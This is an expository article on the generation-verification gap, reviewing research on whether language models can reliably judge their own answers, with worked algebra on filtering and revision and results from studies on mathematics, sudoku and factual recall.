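# Can language models check their own answers? The generation-verification gap and the limits of self-verification

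## What is self-verification, and why might checking be easier than answering?

In self-verification, a language model answers a question and then judges whether its own answer is correct. This is used when nobody is available to read every output. A system has the model propose solutions to a problem, asks the same model to judge each one, and acts on the verdicts. This helps only if the model judges better than it answers, or at least well enough to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Researchers call the accuracy gained by filtering answers this way the generation-verification gap. Computer science and the psychology of memory both offer general reasons to expect a gap, but there is a serious argument that the best known of these reasons does not apply to language models.

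### One model in two roles

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random in proportion to them. It appends that token and repeats the procedure until it draws a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

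$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

Because a language model draws each token at random, the same question can get different answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as the birthday is in autumn. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws vary, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely token.

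This generator can also act as a verifier, with no change to its weights, if the prompt contains the question and a candidate answer and asks whether the answer is right. The verdict can be a written "correct" or "incorrect", or it can be a number. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the model gives to the token "True", which worked much better in early trials than asking the model to state a score. Some systems also ask for an explanation of what is wrong. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) treats this critic role as separate from yes-or-no verification, because a model can reject a wrong answer and still misdescribe the error.

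### What a system does with the verdicts

The simplest use of verification is selection. The system samples *k* answers, has the verifier score each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. Selection never changes an answer, so it can help only when at least one sample is correct.

Revision requires more of self-verification, because the model's verdict now decides when to stop, and if it mistakenly rejects a correct answer, the next attempt may replace that answer with a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used what was then the usual sequence of three prompts. The first gets an answer, the second has the model review that answer and write feedback, and the third repeats the original question with the feedback included.

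A system can also train the model on the approved answers, adjusting its weights to make similar answers more likely. Mistakes last longest with this use because the model is trained to imitate any wrong answer the verifier approves.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes an early and influential experiment in selecting among a model's answers. The researchers collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, called GSM8K, and briefly trained a generator on most of them. They then sampled 100 solutions per training problem and labelled a solution correct if its final number matched the known answer, so some solutions labelled correct had faulty reasoning. A second network, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. On new problems, the generator produced 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. With the verifier, a model of 6 billion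 parameters slightly outperformed a model of 175 billion that answered once. Accuracy began to fall past 400 samples per problem, apparently because larger samples contain more wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

GPT-4 surpassed these scores two years later, solving 95.5% of a sample of 200 GSM8K problems with a single answer per problem in tests by Huang and colleagues. But the method lasted, as did Cobbe and colleagues' remark in its favour that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general". Their verifier was a separate network trained on hundreds of thousands of labels derived from known answers, so it was not an example of self-verification.

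### Feedback from inside and outside the model

Huang and colleagues call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises an answer using only its own review. External feedback comes from another source, such as a person, another model, a reference answer or a tool. The most dependable external source is a sound verifier, a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Reference answers are the most misleading source in an experiment, because if the loop stops as soon as the model's answer matches the reference, the model appears to correct itself even though it didn't identify the correct answer on its own.

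When a model writes a test and a computer runs it, the check is only partly external. Suppose a model writes a function to return the median of a list, along with a test that requires the result 2 for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. The computer runs the function and reports whether it returned 2 or crashed, which is outside information about what the function does. But the model supplied the result that the function should return, and that result is wrong, because the median is 2.5. The test would therefore reject a correct function and accept one with the same mistake.

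### Finding a solution against checking one

The classical argument that checking is easier comes from complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains the problems that some program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, meaning that their solutions are quick to check but slow to find, though nobody has proved this.

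Graph colouring is a standard example of a problem where checking an answer is easier than finding one. A triangular prism has six corners and nine edges: three around the top, three around the bottom and three uprights. The task is to give each corner one of three colours so that no edge joins two corners of the same colour. There are $3^6 = 729$ ways to colour the corners, but only 12 work, because the top triangle needs three different colours (6 arrangements) and each arrangement leaves 2 for the bottom triangle that avoid a clash along the uprights. Checking a proposed colouring requires looking at only nine edges.

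A person can colour a prism in seconds without trying all 729 colourings, but as graphs get larger, the number of possible colourings grows much faster than the number of edges to check. With 30 corners there are $3^{30}$ colourings, about 206 trillion, while a graph that can be drawn without crossing lines has at most 84 edges. Clever methods avoid most of the search, but graph colouring is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every graph would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

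Writing from left to right can also make answering harder. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives factoring as an example. A program can easily produce true statements about prime factors by picking two primes first and multiplying them. A model that has to complete "The prime factors of 8,633 are" gets the product first and must find 89 and 97, while a verifier needs only one multiplication. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a more general result. If P and NP differ, there is an efficient language model and a quickly checkable condition such that no efficient token-by-token model generates exactly the first model's texts that meet the condition. Sampling from the first model and discarding the texts that fail does generate them, but it may take a very large number of samples.

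These statements are about worst cases and depend on the unproved assumption. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that for many problems generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one, but no one has proved this for the problems in NP.

### Recognition against recall

Most questions people ask a language model are very different from graph colouring. Factual questions involve little or no search, so the argument that checking is easier comes from memory. People who can't recall a name unaided can often recognise it in a list, because the candidate answer acts as a cue. They can often predict that they will recognise it.

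Something similar happens in language models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, asking about each fact in both directions. For example, a model may name the Boardwalk when asked which club hosted Oasis's first show, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% if the question reversed it. When the models could choose from four options, the reverse questions were no harder than the forward ones for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine.

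This is good evidence that models can recognise answers they fail to produce. It is weaker evidence for self-verification, because picking the best of four prepared options is a different task from judging one answer alone. The difficulty also depends heavily on how plausible the wrong answers are. Davidson and colleagues observe that if the question is the capital of France, a verifier will reject "Banana" far more easily than "London". When a model checks its own answers, the wrong ones are mostly plausible, like "London".

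### A short decision against a long answer

Checking may also be easier because its output can be shorter. A verdict can be a single token, while a solution may run to hundreds, any of which could be wrong. If a solution has 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, and one mistake ruins the result, only about 37% of solutions will be correct. But a careful check has to go through the same 100 steps, so the verifier's advantage is somewhat smaller than the difference in output length suggests.

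Kalai and colleagues turned the intuition into a theorem. To generate only valid text, they argue, a model must implicitly answer "is this valid?" for every candidate it might produce. They build a verifier out of the generator by accepting any text to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible errors. They test this verifier on a mixture, half valid texts and half errors picked at random, and write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ for the share it misjudges. If $V$ is the set of valid texts, the generator's own error rate satisfies

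$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ measures miscalibration and is small after a model's initial training. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that misjudges 20% of the mixture will thus generate errors roughly 40% of the time or more.

Under this inequality, generating is at least about twice as error-prone as one particular kind of judging, but that doesn't guarantee that a model will catch the errors it actually makes. The theorem's wrong answers are chosen at random, and its verifier accepts any answer to which the generator assigns a high enough probability, including the generator's most common mistakes.

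### The retrieval objection

Stechly and colleagues reject the inference from complexity theory that language models should find checking easier than answering. Complexity theory counts the operations an algorithm performs. If a language model instead works by approximate retrieval, producing text that resembles what its training data contained in similar contexts, its performance should depend largely on how much similar text it has seen rather than on the number of operations. The web might well contain more solved puzzles than careful refutations of wrong solutions, in which case checking could even be harder than answering. In their experiments, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, although checking a colouring only requires going through the edges once to confirm that each joins two different colours.

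Those who raise this objection say it holds only to the extent that models retrieve. It does seem to show that we can't infer that a model will check a problem well from the fact that the problem is in NP. We have to measure how well it checks. The objection is much weaker against the argument from recognition, which says that models retrieve better with the answer in view. Davidson and colleagues found this pattern when they trained eight open models on invented facts, which the models could confirm before they could produce them. The objection also loses some force against models that write out long reasoning before giving a verdict. A model that lists the nine edges of the prism and compares the colours one edge at a time is carrying out the check, so the number of steps matters again.

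### Why was the first answer wrong?

Near the start of their paper, Huang and colleagues ask why, if a model can correct its answer, it didn't give the correct one in the first place.

Part of the explanation is that models produce text one token at a time and do not compare whole answers. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. With probability 0.4, it answers "Canberra" and stops. With probability 0.6, it begins with "The answer is" and continues with Sydney (0.25 overall), Melbourne (0.2) or Canberra (0.15). Choosing the most likely token at each step produces "The answer is Sydney", even though "Canberra" alone is the most likely complete answer. Finding the most likely complete answer is a search problem, and *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that it can be hard even when each next-token probability is quick to compute. In *Are LLMs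 Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that the correct answer is often among a model's high-probability candidates but is not the one it gives.

Models hardly ever generate the right answer to some questions. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three small open models. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared, but a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked it above every wrong answer the model had generated. The classifier had learned from labelled examples, so the result shows that the information was inside the model, but not that the model would have given the right verdict if asked.

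The other part of the explanation is computation. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without preliminary reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Letting models reason first recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. A second look can help in the same way, by using more computation.

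Huang and colleagues are sceptical. They argue that if the first prompt was good, the first answer should already be the best the model can give with that prompt and sampling method. Asking for a review only adds to the prompt, which may pull the model away from a right answer as easily as from a wrong one. "Best" is too strong, because sampling can miss better answers that the model is able to produce. But their argument does suggest that a review must add something the first attempt lacked, and current models leave less to add because they reason at length before answering. When GPT-5 reasons first, its disadvantage on reverse questions shrinks from 9 points to 2.

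## How is the generation-verification gap measured, and what did the first measurements show?

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) formally defined the generation-verification gap and measured it in more than 20 open models. Some short algebra helps in interpreting their results by showing how good a verifier has to be before filtering helps, and why revision requires more of the same verifier than selection does.

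### Accuracy before and after filtering

Song and colleagues illustrate the definition with a school mathematics problem. Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so the correct answer is $10. A model answers five times. Three solutions give $10, one gives $6, and one gives $8 after adding a $2 bonus that isn't in the problem. The verifier accepts two of the correct solutions and the $8 one. It rejects the $6 solution and the third correct solution, which starts from the pay per minute. Accuracy rises from 60% (3 of 5) before filtering to 66.7% (2 of 3) after it, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

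For the general definition, let $G(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the generator gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $s_V(x,y)$ be the verifier's score for that answer. A function $w$ turns scores into weights, and the weights produce an adjusted generator $G_V$:

$$G_V(y \mid x) \;\propto\; G(y \mid x)\, w\big(s_V(x,y)\big)$$

If $J$ is the average accuracy over all problems, the gap is

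$$\mathrm{gap}(G,V) = J(G_V) - J(G)$$

In the babysitting example, accepted answers get a weight of 1 and rejected answers get 0, which is filtering. Weights can also rise smoothly with the score, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, so that low-scoring answers become rarer but are not removed. When the same model generates and verifies the answers, the gap measures the value of self-verification.

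The verifier in the example judged three of the five solutions correctly. The generator was right just as often, yet filtering still produced a gain. A verifier that accepted every solution would also have judged three correctly, but its gap would have been zero. A model therefore doesn't need to judge more accurately than it answers for filtering to help, and the share of correct verdicts doesn't reliably predict how much it will help.

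A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room for improvement on that problem and then averages over problems:

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(G,V) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{J_x(G_V) - J_x(G)}{1 - J_x(G)}\right]$$

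For the babysitting problem, the relative gap is 6.7 divided by 40, or about 17%, so filtering removed about a sixth of the errors. Averaged over problems, gains and losses of the same size can count very differently. A rise from 10% to 20% on one problem counts as +11%, while a fall from 90% to 80% on another counts as −100%. On a set of sudoku puzzles, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model had a gap of only −0.8 points but a relative gap of −36%.

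### How good does the verifier have to be?

Suppose a generator answers a problem correctly with probability $p$. The verifier accepts a right answer with probability $t$, its true positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability $f$, its false positive rate. Of all the answers, a share $pt$ will be right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ will be wrong and accepted. The accuracy of the accepted answers, which statisticians call precision, is therefore

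$$\frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Subtracting the original accuracy $p$ gives the gap for this problem:

$$\frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{pt + (1-p)f}$$

Unless $p$ is 0 or 1, every part of this expression except $t-f$ is positive, so filtering helps if $t$ is greater than $f$, does nothing if they are equal, and does harm if $f$ is greater. If $p$ is 0 or 1, the gap is zero whatever the verifier does, because the answers are all wrong or all right.

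A generator might be right 30% of the time, with a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier would accept 270 of the 300 right ones and 280 of the 700 wrong ones. About 49% of the 550 accepted answers would then be right, a gain of 19 points over the generator alone, but a user who trusts an accepted answer would still be wrong slightly more often than right.

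The calculation is simpler in odds. Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $t/f$. Here the odds start at 3 to 7, the ratio is 9 to 4, and the odds end at 27 to 28. Precision therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, not their difference. A much stricter verifier that accepted 9% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones would reach the same 49%. But it would accept only one answer in 18, so a system that resamples until an answer passes would need about ten times as many samples. Reducing false positives raises precision quickly. If the original verifier accepted 10% of wrong answers instead of 40%, precision would be 79%. A sound verifier has $f = 0$, so its precision is 100% however many right answers it rejects.

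A larger relative gap does not prove that a model has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the gap can also grow when only the generator improves. By the same algebra, if the verifier stays fixed at $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.4$ while the generator's accuracy rises from 10% to 80%, the relative gap rises from 11% to 50%.

### Why revision demands more

When a model revises its answers, the outcome depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right answers it spoils. Call the share of wrong answers repaired $r$ and the share of right answers spoiled $s$. If accuracy starts at $p$, revision changes it by

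$$(1-p)\,r - p\,s$$

Revision raises accuracy only if repairs outweigh spoilings, which requires

$$\frac{r}{s} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model that is right half the time improves its accuracy by revising its answers if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one to a wrong one. At 90% accuracy, it must be more than nine times as likely, because there are nine right answers for every wrong one. At 99%, it must be more than 99 times as likely.

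The same verifier can therefore raise accuracy when used for selection and lower it when used for revision. If the generator gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, resampling until the verifier from the last example accepts an answer raises accuracy to 95%. If the model instead switches its answer whenever the verifier rejects it, it corrects 60% of the wrong answers but also spoils 10% of the right ones. The ratio of these two rates is six, but it must exceed nine for revision to raise accuracy, so accuracy falls to 87%. Selection avoids this loss because the model replaces a wrongly rejected answer with a new sample, which will probably be right too. Revision is harder still on questions with more than two possible answers, because the model can replace one wrong answer with another.

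Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how often open models repaired wrong answers and spoiled right ones when they reviewed their answers without outside help. The table gives two cases from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and one from GSM8K. The ratios are calculated from Zhang's counts.

| Model and test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved | Change in accuracy (points) |
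|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 6.1 | 14.6 | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers. The smaller one changed right answers to wrong ones more than three times as often, yet its accuracy rose 25.5 points while the larger one became less accurate. This happened because the smaller model had few right answers to begin with. On BoolQ, Olmo corrected far fewer errors than Llama but still did better because it kept its right answers. A high correction rate is therefore weak evidence that a model should revise its answers.

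Other researchers have split revision in the same way. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates a model's ability to keep right answers from its ability to fix wrong ones, and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) applies a similar pair of rates to other steps that a system might take with an answer. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) follows a single question through repeated revisions in which the model sees only its latest answer. If $r$ and $s$ stay the same in every round, the chance of a right answer approaches

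$$\frac{r}{r+s}$$

With $r = 0.35$ and $s = 0.05$, this limit is 87.5%. A single revision raises accuracy only if it starts below the limit. If accuracy starts above the limit, revising lowers it, and further rounds don't recover the loss.

### Why pooled figures can mislead

The formula for filtering applies to one problem at a time. If it is applied to the total numbers of right and wrong answers across a whole test, it can show a large gain where there is none.

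Suppose a test has two problems. The generator solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time. The verifier accepts every answer to the easy problem and a tenth of the answers to the hard problem, regardless of whether they are right. With 100 answers to each, the verifier accepts 90 right and 10 wrong answers to the easy problem, and 1 right and 9 wrong answers to the hard one. Of the 110 accepted answers, 91 are right, so pooled precision is about 83%, while the generator's accuracy is 50%. The pooled true and false positive rates also look excellent, at $t = 0.91$ and $f = 0.19$.

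But a system that resamples each problem until the verifier accepts an answer gains no accuracy. It still gets the easy problem right 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. The verifier can distinguish the hard problem from the easy one, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either problem. Such a verifier might still be useful for deciding which questions to pass to a person.

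Pooling can also hide a real gain. Suppose another verifier accepts 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong answers to the easy problem, and all right answers and 80% of wrong answers to the hard one. It accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones on both problems, and resampling raises average accuracy from 50% to about 53%. But pooled precision is only 28%, because most of the answers it accepts are wrong answers to the hard problem.

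Song and colleagues avoid this error because their definition reweights the answers within each problem, so their measure gives a gap of zero in the two-problem example. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) pool the answers in each dataset and define "verifier gain" as precision minus the generator's accuracy. They expect accuracy under unlimited resampling to converge to the pooled precision, but the two-problem example shows that it doesn't always. They found that pairs of models with a higher verifier gain also tended to improve more from actual resampling. That supports using verifier gain to rank pairs, but it doesn't establish that any one pair will improve by that amount.

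### The first measurements

Song and colleagues tested base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or hold conversations. They avoided models with later training because it can include self-improvement steps, which make the results harder to interpret. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers of up to 512 tokens to each problem, with four worked examples in the prompt, and then judged each answer once. The main tests were GSM8K and MATH, which has harder mathematics problems.

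The models judged answers in three ways:

- In *multiple choice*, the model labels the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect" without any reasoning. The score is the probability of "Correct" divided by the combined probability of the two labels.
- In *chain of thought*, the model writes a justification of up to 50 words and then gives either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 1 to 10.
- In a *tournament*, the model compares answers in pairs and the winner of each pair goes on to the next round.

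Multiple choice and scoring need a threshold for accepting answers, which can be the same score for every problem or a fixed percentile of each problem's scores. The choice makes a large difference. With multiple choice on GSM8K, the smallest Qwen-2 model gained 3.4 points with a percentile threshold and lost 6.6 when it accepted every answer scoring above 0.8. Song and colleagues report the thresholds that worked best, and finding those requires known answers, so a system without known answers might do somewhat worse. The best thresholds were similar across most models, though, which suggests a developer could find one on a small model and use it on a large one.

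They also calculated the gap before any retraining. When they then trained models on the accepted answers, the accuracy of two models rose by more than the gap, because training also taught them to put answers in the expected format. Counting this formatting gain as self-improvement would have overstated what the verdicts contributed. Over repeated rounds of training, the gap soon shrank to almost nothing.

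### Larger models gain more

The smallest models gained little from judging their own answers. Song and colleagues write that the gap was zero or negative under nearly all methods for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 models and for Llama-2 7B. But their results fit that description only for Qwen-1.5. The other two models gained between 2 and 5 points on GSM8K when they judged answers by multiple choice with a percentile threshold. All three gained less than one point when they had to justify their verdicts in writing.

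Among larger models, the relative gap rose with pre-training computation, at least for some ways of judging. When models scored answers from 1 to 10, the gap rose from about zero in the smallest Qwen-1.5 model to 15% in the largest, and from 0.4% to 12% across three sizes of Llama-2. Song and colleagues conjecture that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of pre-training computation. The absolute gap had no such trend. It was 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points across four sizes of Qwen-2.

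Part of the rise in the relative gap must be arithmetic, because for a fixed verifier the relative gap rises with accuracy, and the accuracy of the Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K rose from 11% to 75% with size. A rough correction is to calculate the ratio $t/f$ that would produce the reported gains if all problems were equally hard. This ratio is about 1 for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, meaning its scores carried no information, and about 1.14 for the largest. The true ratios are probably higher, because filtering can't change the result on problems that a model always or never solves. The larger models still seem to have verified answers better, though by less than the relative gap might suggest.

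Written judgements were more reliable than multiple choice. They produced a gain in every medium-sized and large model on GSM8K, while multiple choice with one of the percentile thresholds raised the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 7B by 7.4 points and lowered that of the 14B model by 5.6. Every model whose scores Song and colleagues plotted gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score, so the models scored their own answers generously. The methods also often disagreed about which answers were right. Keeping only the answers that passed multiple choice and both kinds of written judgement gave the largest Qwen-2 model a gain of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method.

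The trend with size probably does not extend to the models people use now. When Song and colleagues repeated some tests on models trained to follow instructions, the relative gap rose steadily with size in Llama-2-Chat, which has only three sizes, but not in Qwen-1.5-Chat or Qwen-2.5-Instruct. Lu and colleagues later found almost no gain from self-verification in newer models trained to reason at length, probably because these models already check their work while solving a problem.

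### When one model checks another

In self-verification, the same model generates and judges the answers, so a small gap in a strong model could mean either that it judges poorly or that its errors are hard to spot. To separate these explanations, Song and colleagues had each model judge the answers of every other model in its family. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, for Qwen-2 on GSM8K with multiple choice.

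| Generator (accuracy) | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B (26.2%) | 3.4 | 8.4 | 13.4 | 24.9 |
| 1.5B (48.8%) | 5.2 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 21.6 |
| 7B (76.4%) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 11.5 |
| 72B (81.7%) | −4.1 | −1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

With the largest model as verifier, the smallest model's accuracy almost doubled, from 26% to 51%. Song and colleagues conclude that the gap grows with the size of the verifier and shrinks with the size of the generator. This is broadly right, with a few exceptions. For example, the smallest verifier improved the accuracy of the 1.5B and 7B models more than it improved its own.

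Better generators have less room for improvement, which explains some of the decline down each column. The odds formula removes that effect, again on the rough assumption that all problems are equally hard. By this calculation, the 72B model was 2.9 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one when it judged the smallest model's answers, 2.5 times for the 1.5B model's, 2.2 times for the 7B model's, and only 1.2 times for its own. The 7B and 72B generators differ by only five points in accuracy, so having less room for improvement can't explain such a sharp drop between them.

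The paper attributes this to stronger generators making errors that are harder to detect. Another possibility is that whatever led a model to a wrong answer also leads it to approve that answer. The grid can't separate these explanations, because no other generator was as strong as the 72B model. It does suggest that weak models make poor supervisors, since the two smallest verifiers lowered the largest model's accuracy and the 7B verifier raised it by only one point.

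### Tasks on which no gap appeared

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions. They reasoned that a model can answer a trivia question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking an answer takes the same knowledge. Their results on 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset matched this expectation. The largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed its accuracy by less than a third of a percentage point. No model gained as much as one point, and a few lost one or two.

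This evidence is weaker than it looks. The reported results on factual questions all use multiple choice, the less dependable method, in which the models judge answers without reasoning about them first. A model may also give the same wrong date 128 times, in which case even a perfect verifier has no better answer to select. Davidson and colleagues dispute the general conclusion because they found a gap in an experiment with invented facts, though only when the model's exposure to each fact in training fell within a certain range.

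The sudoku results were more surprising. Solving sudoku grids of arbitrary size is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), while checking a solution is quick. Song and colleagues used 288 four-by-four puzzles. To check a solution, a model has to confirm that each row, column and block, 12 in all, contains the digits 1 to 4, and that the starting digits are unchanged. The prompt stated these rules.

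Only three base models gained noticeably from filtering. It raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 8.8% to 25.8%, proportionally far more than any model gained by checking its own answers in mathematics. The instruction-tuned version of that model improved even more, from 8.2% to 31.1%. Llama-3.1 70B went from 1.7% to 7.2%, and the largest Qwen-1.5 model gained about one percentage point. For nearly all the others, including the 70B versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, the gap was close to zero or negative.

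Low accuracy alone doesn't explain these failures. Qwen-2 7B solved 2.1% of the puzzles, and by the odds formula, a verifier as good as the 72B model at telling right answers from wrong ones would have raised that to roughly 7%, but using its own verdicts did not change its accuracy. Song and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked sudoku, so only the largest models can reason through an unfamiliar check. This fits the objection that Stechly and colleagues raised against arguing from complexity theory, but it is a guess made after seeing the results, and the experiment did not test it.

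## For which kinds of task is checking easier for a language model?

Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps by what the verifier has to judge. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A computational gap is the difference between finding a solution, such as a graph colouring, and confirming that it works. An aesthetic gap concerns taste. People who could never write like Shakespeare can tell that he wrote well, and language models sometimes prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. Nearly all the measurements concern the first two gaps, because researchers can score facts and computations against known answers but can't do the same for taste. Researchers can also tie a fact to particular training sentences, which let Davidson and colleagues watch a factual gap open and close during training.

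### Facts that a model can confirm before it can recall them

Nobody knows how often a model has read about a given real fact, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, 25 in each of six subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models were a small version (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger version (11 to 14 billion) each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The training text contained statements but no questions. After each pass through the text, they tested generation by asking what cures the disease, and verification by asking whether Hoibalbali cures it. For verification, they asked both whether the answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a model couldn't do well just by agreeing.

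All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. At some points in training, a model verified facts well above chance while recalling almost none of them. The gap narrowed with further training, although the smallest Phi-4 model had a gap throughout. Training loss, the usual measure of progress, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

The models also lost recall first. When Davidson and colleagues then trained them on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts, recall of the invented facts collapsed, while verification declined gradually and then levelled off, at a higher level in larger models and in models that had been trained longer on the invented facts.

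In the last part of the experiment, every training sentence changed to give a new answer. The models then gave the new answer when asked for it, and almost never the old one, but they confirmed both when asked to verify them. The training text didn't include any statement that the old answer had become false. Such statements are often missing from real text too, since an article about a new minister rarely adds that the previous one no longer holds the post. A model that confirms both answers can't use its own verdicts to filter out the outdated one.

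All of this would make sense if the models verify by familiarity, accepting two names that they have often read together. The false statements may have tested little more than familiarity. For example, the researchers tested whether a model would reject a wrong pairing by asking whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. They used real diseases so that the question had a definite answer, but a model has read a great deal about malaria, and none of it mentions Hoibalbali. The model's own wrong answers would probably be harder to reject.

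### Share prices, game scores and lottery numbers

Because the training data of commercial models is secret, Davidson and colleagues used press coverage as a rough guide to what the models had read. They asked about three kinds of facts from 2002 to 2024: the closing level of the S&P 500 share index, which many outlets report; the scores of NBA basketball games, which fewer report; and the winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, which hardly anyone discusses after the draw. The false statements were close to the truth. For instance, some changed a game score by up to ten points, and others changed two of the five lottery numbers.

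The abilities appeared in the same order as in the training experiment. With little coverage, the models could neither recall nor verify. With more, they could verify but not recall, and with a lot they could do both. They reached the last stage for earlier years with share prices than with basketball scores, and never fully reached it with lottery numbers.

For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled only half the scores, but it accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If two people disagree about a score and one of them is right, asking the model for the score gives them an even chance of a correct answer. If they instead ask it to judge each claim separately, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. The rest of the time, it will accept both or neither.

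The table gives averages over the three subjects, with the models set to a low level of reasoning. The last column is the ratio $t/f$, the share of true statements accepted divided by the share of false statements accepted. This ratio determines how much filtering improves accuracy.

| Model | Facts recalled | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 4.8 |
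| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 1.8 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 1.5 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | 0.7 |

Davidson and colleagues measure the gap here by subtracting recall from verification accuracy, and conclude that it widens in smaller models. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, but it recalled nothing, largely because it refused most of the harder questions, and it accepted false statements more often than true ones. Guessing scores 50% on verification and almost nothing on recall, so a model can have a wide gap by this measure and still be useless as a verifier. The ratio falls with size in both families, so the smaller models were worse at both verifying and recalling.

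More reasoning made little difference. At a medium reasoning level, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements and 39% of false ones, so the ratio between the two rates stayed at 2.3. Recall hardly changed either. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts, but they compared it with no reasoning at all.

The models were also more likely to attempt to verify an answer than to give one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to supply lottery numbers, but no model declined to verify them. In one case, a Gemini model accepted the numbers for a 2002 draw, reasoning that statements in such prompts usually match the dataset they come from. That is a guess about how the test was built, so it wouldn't help the model judge its own answers.

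The models also showed signs of the trouble with updates. When asked whether a song had held a certain place in the Billboard chart in a given week, they were more likely to wrongly accept a song that had held that place in the previous or following week than a random song from the top ten.

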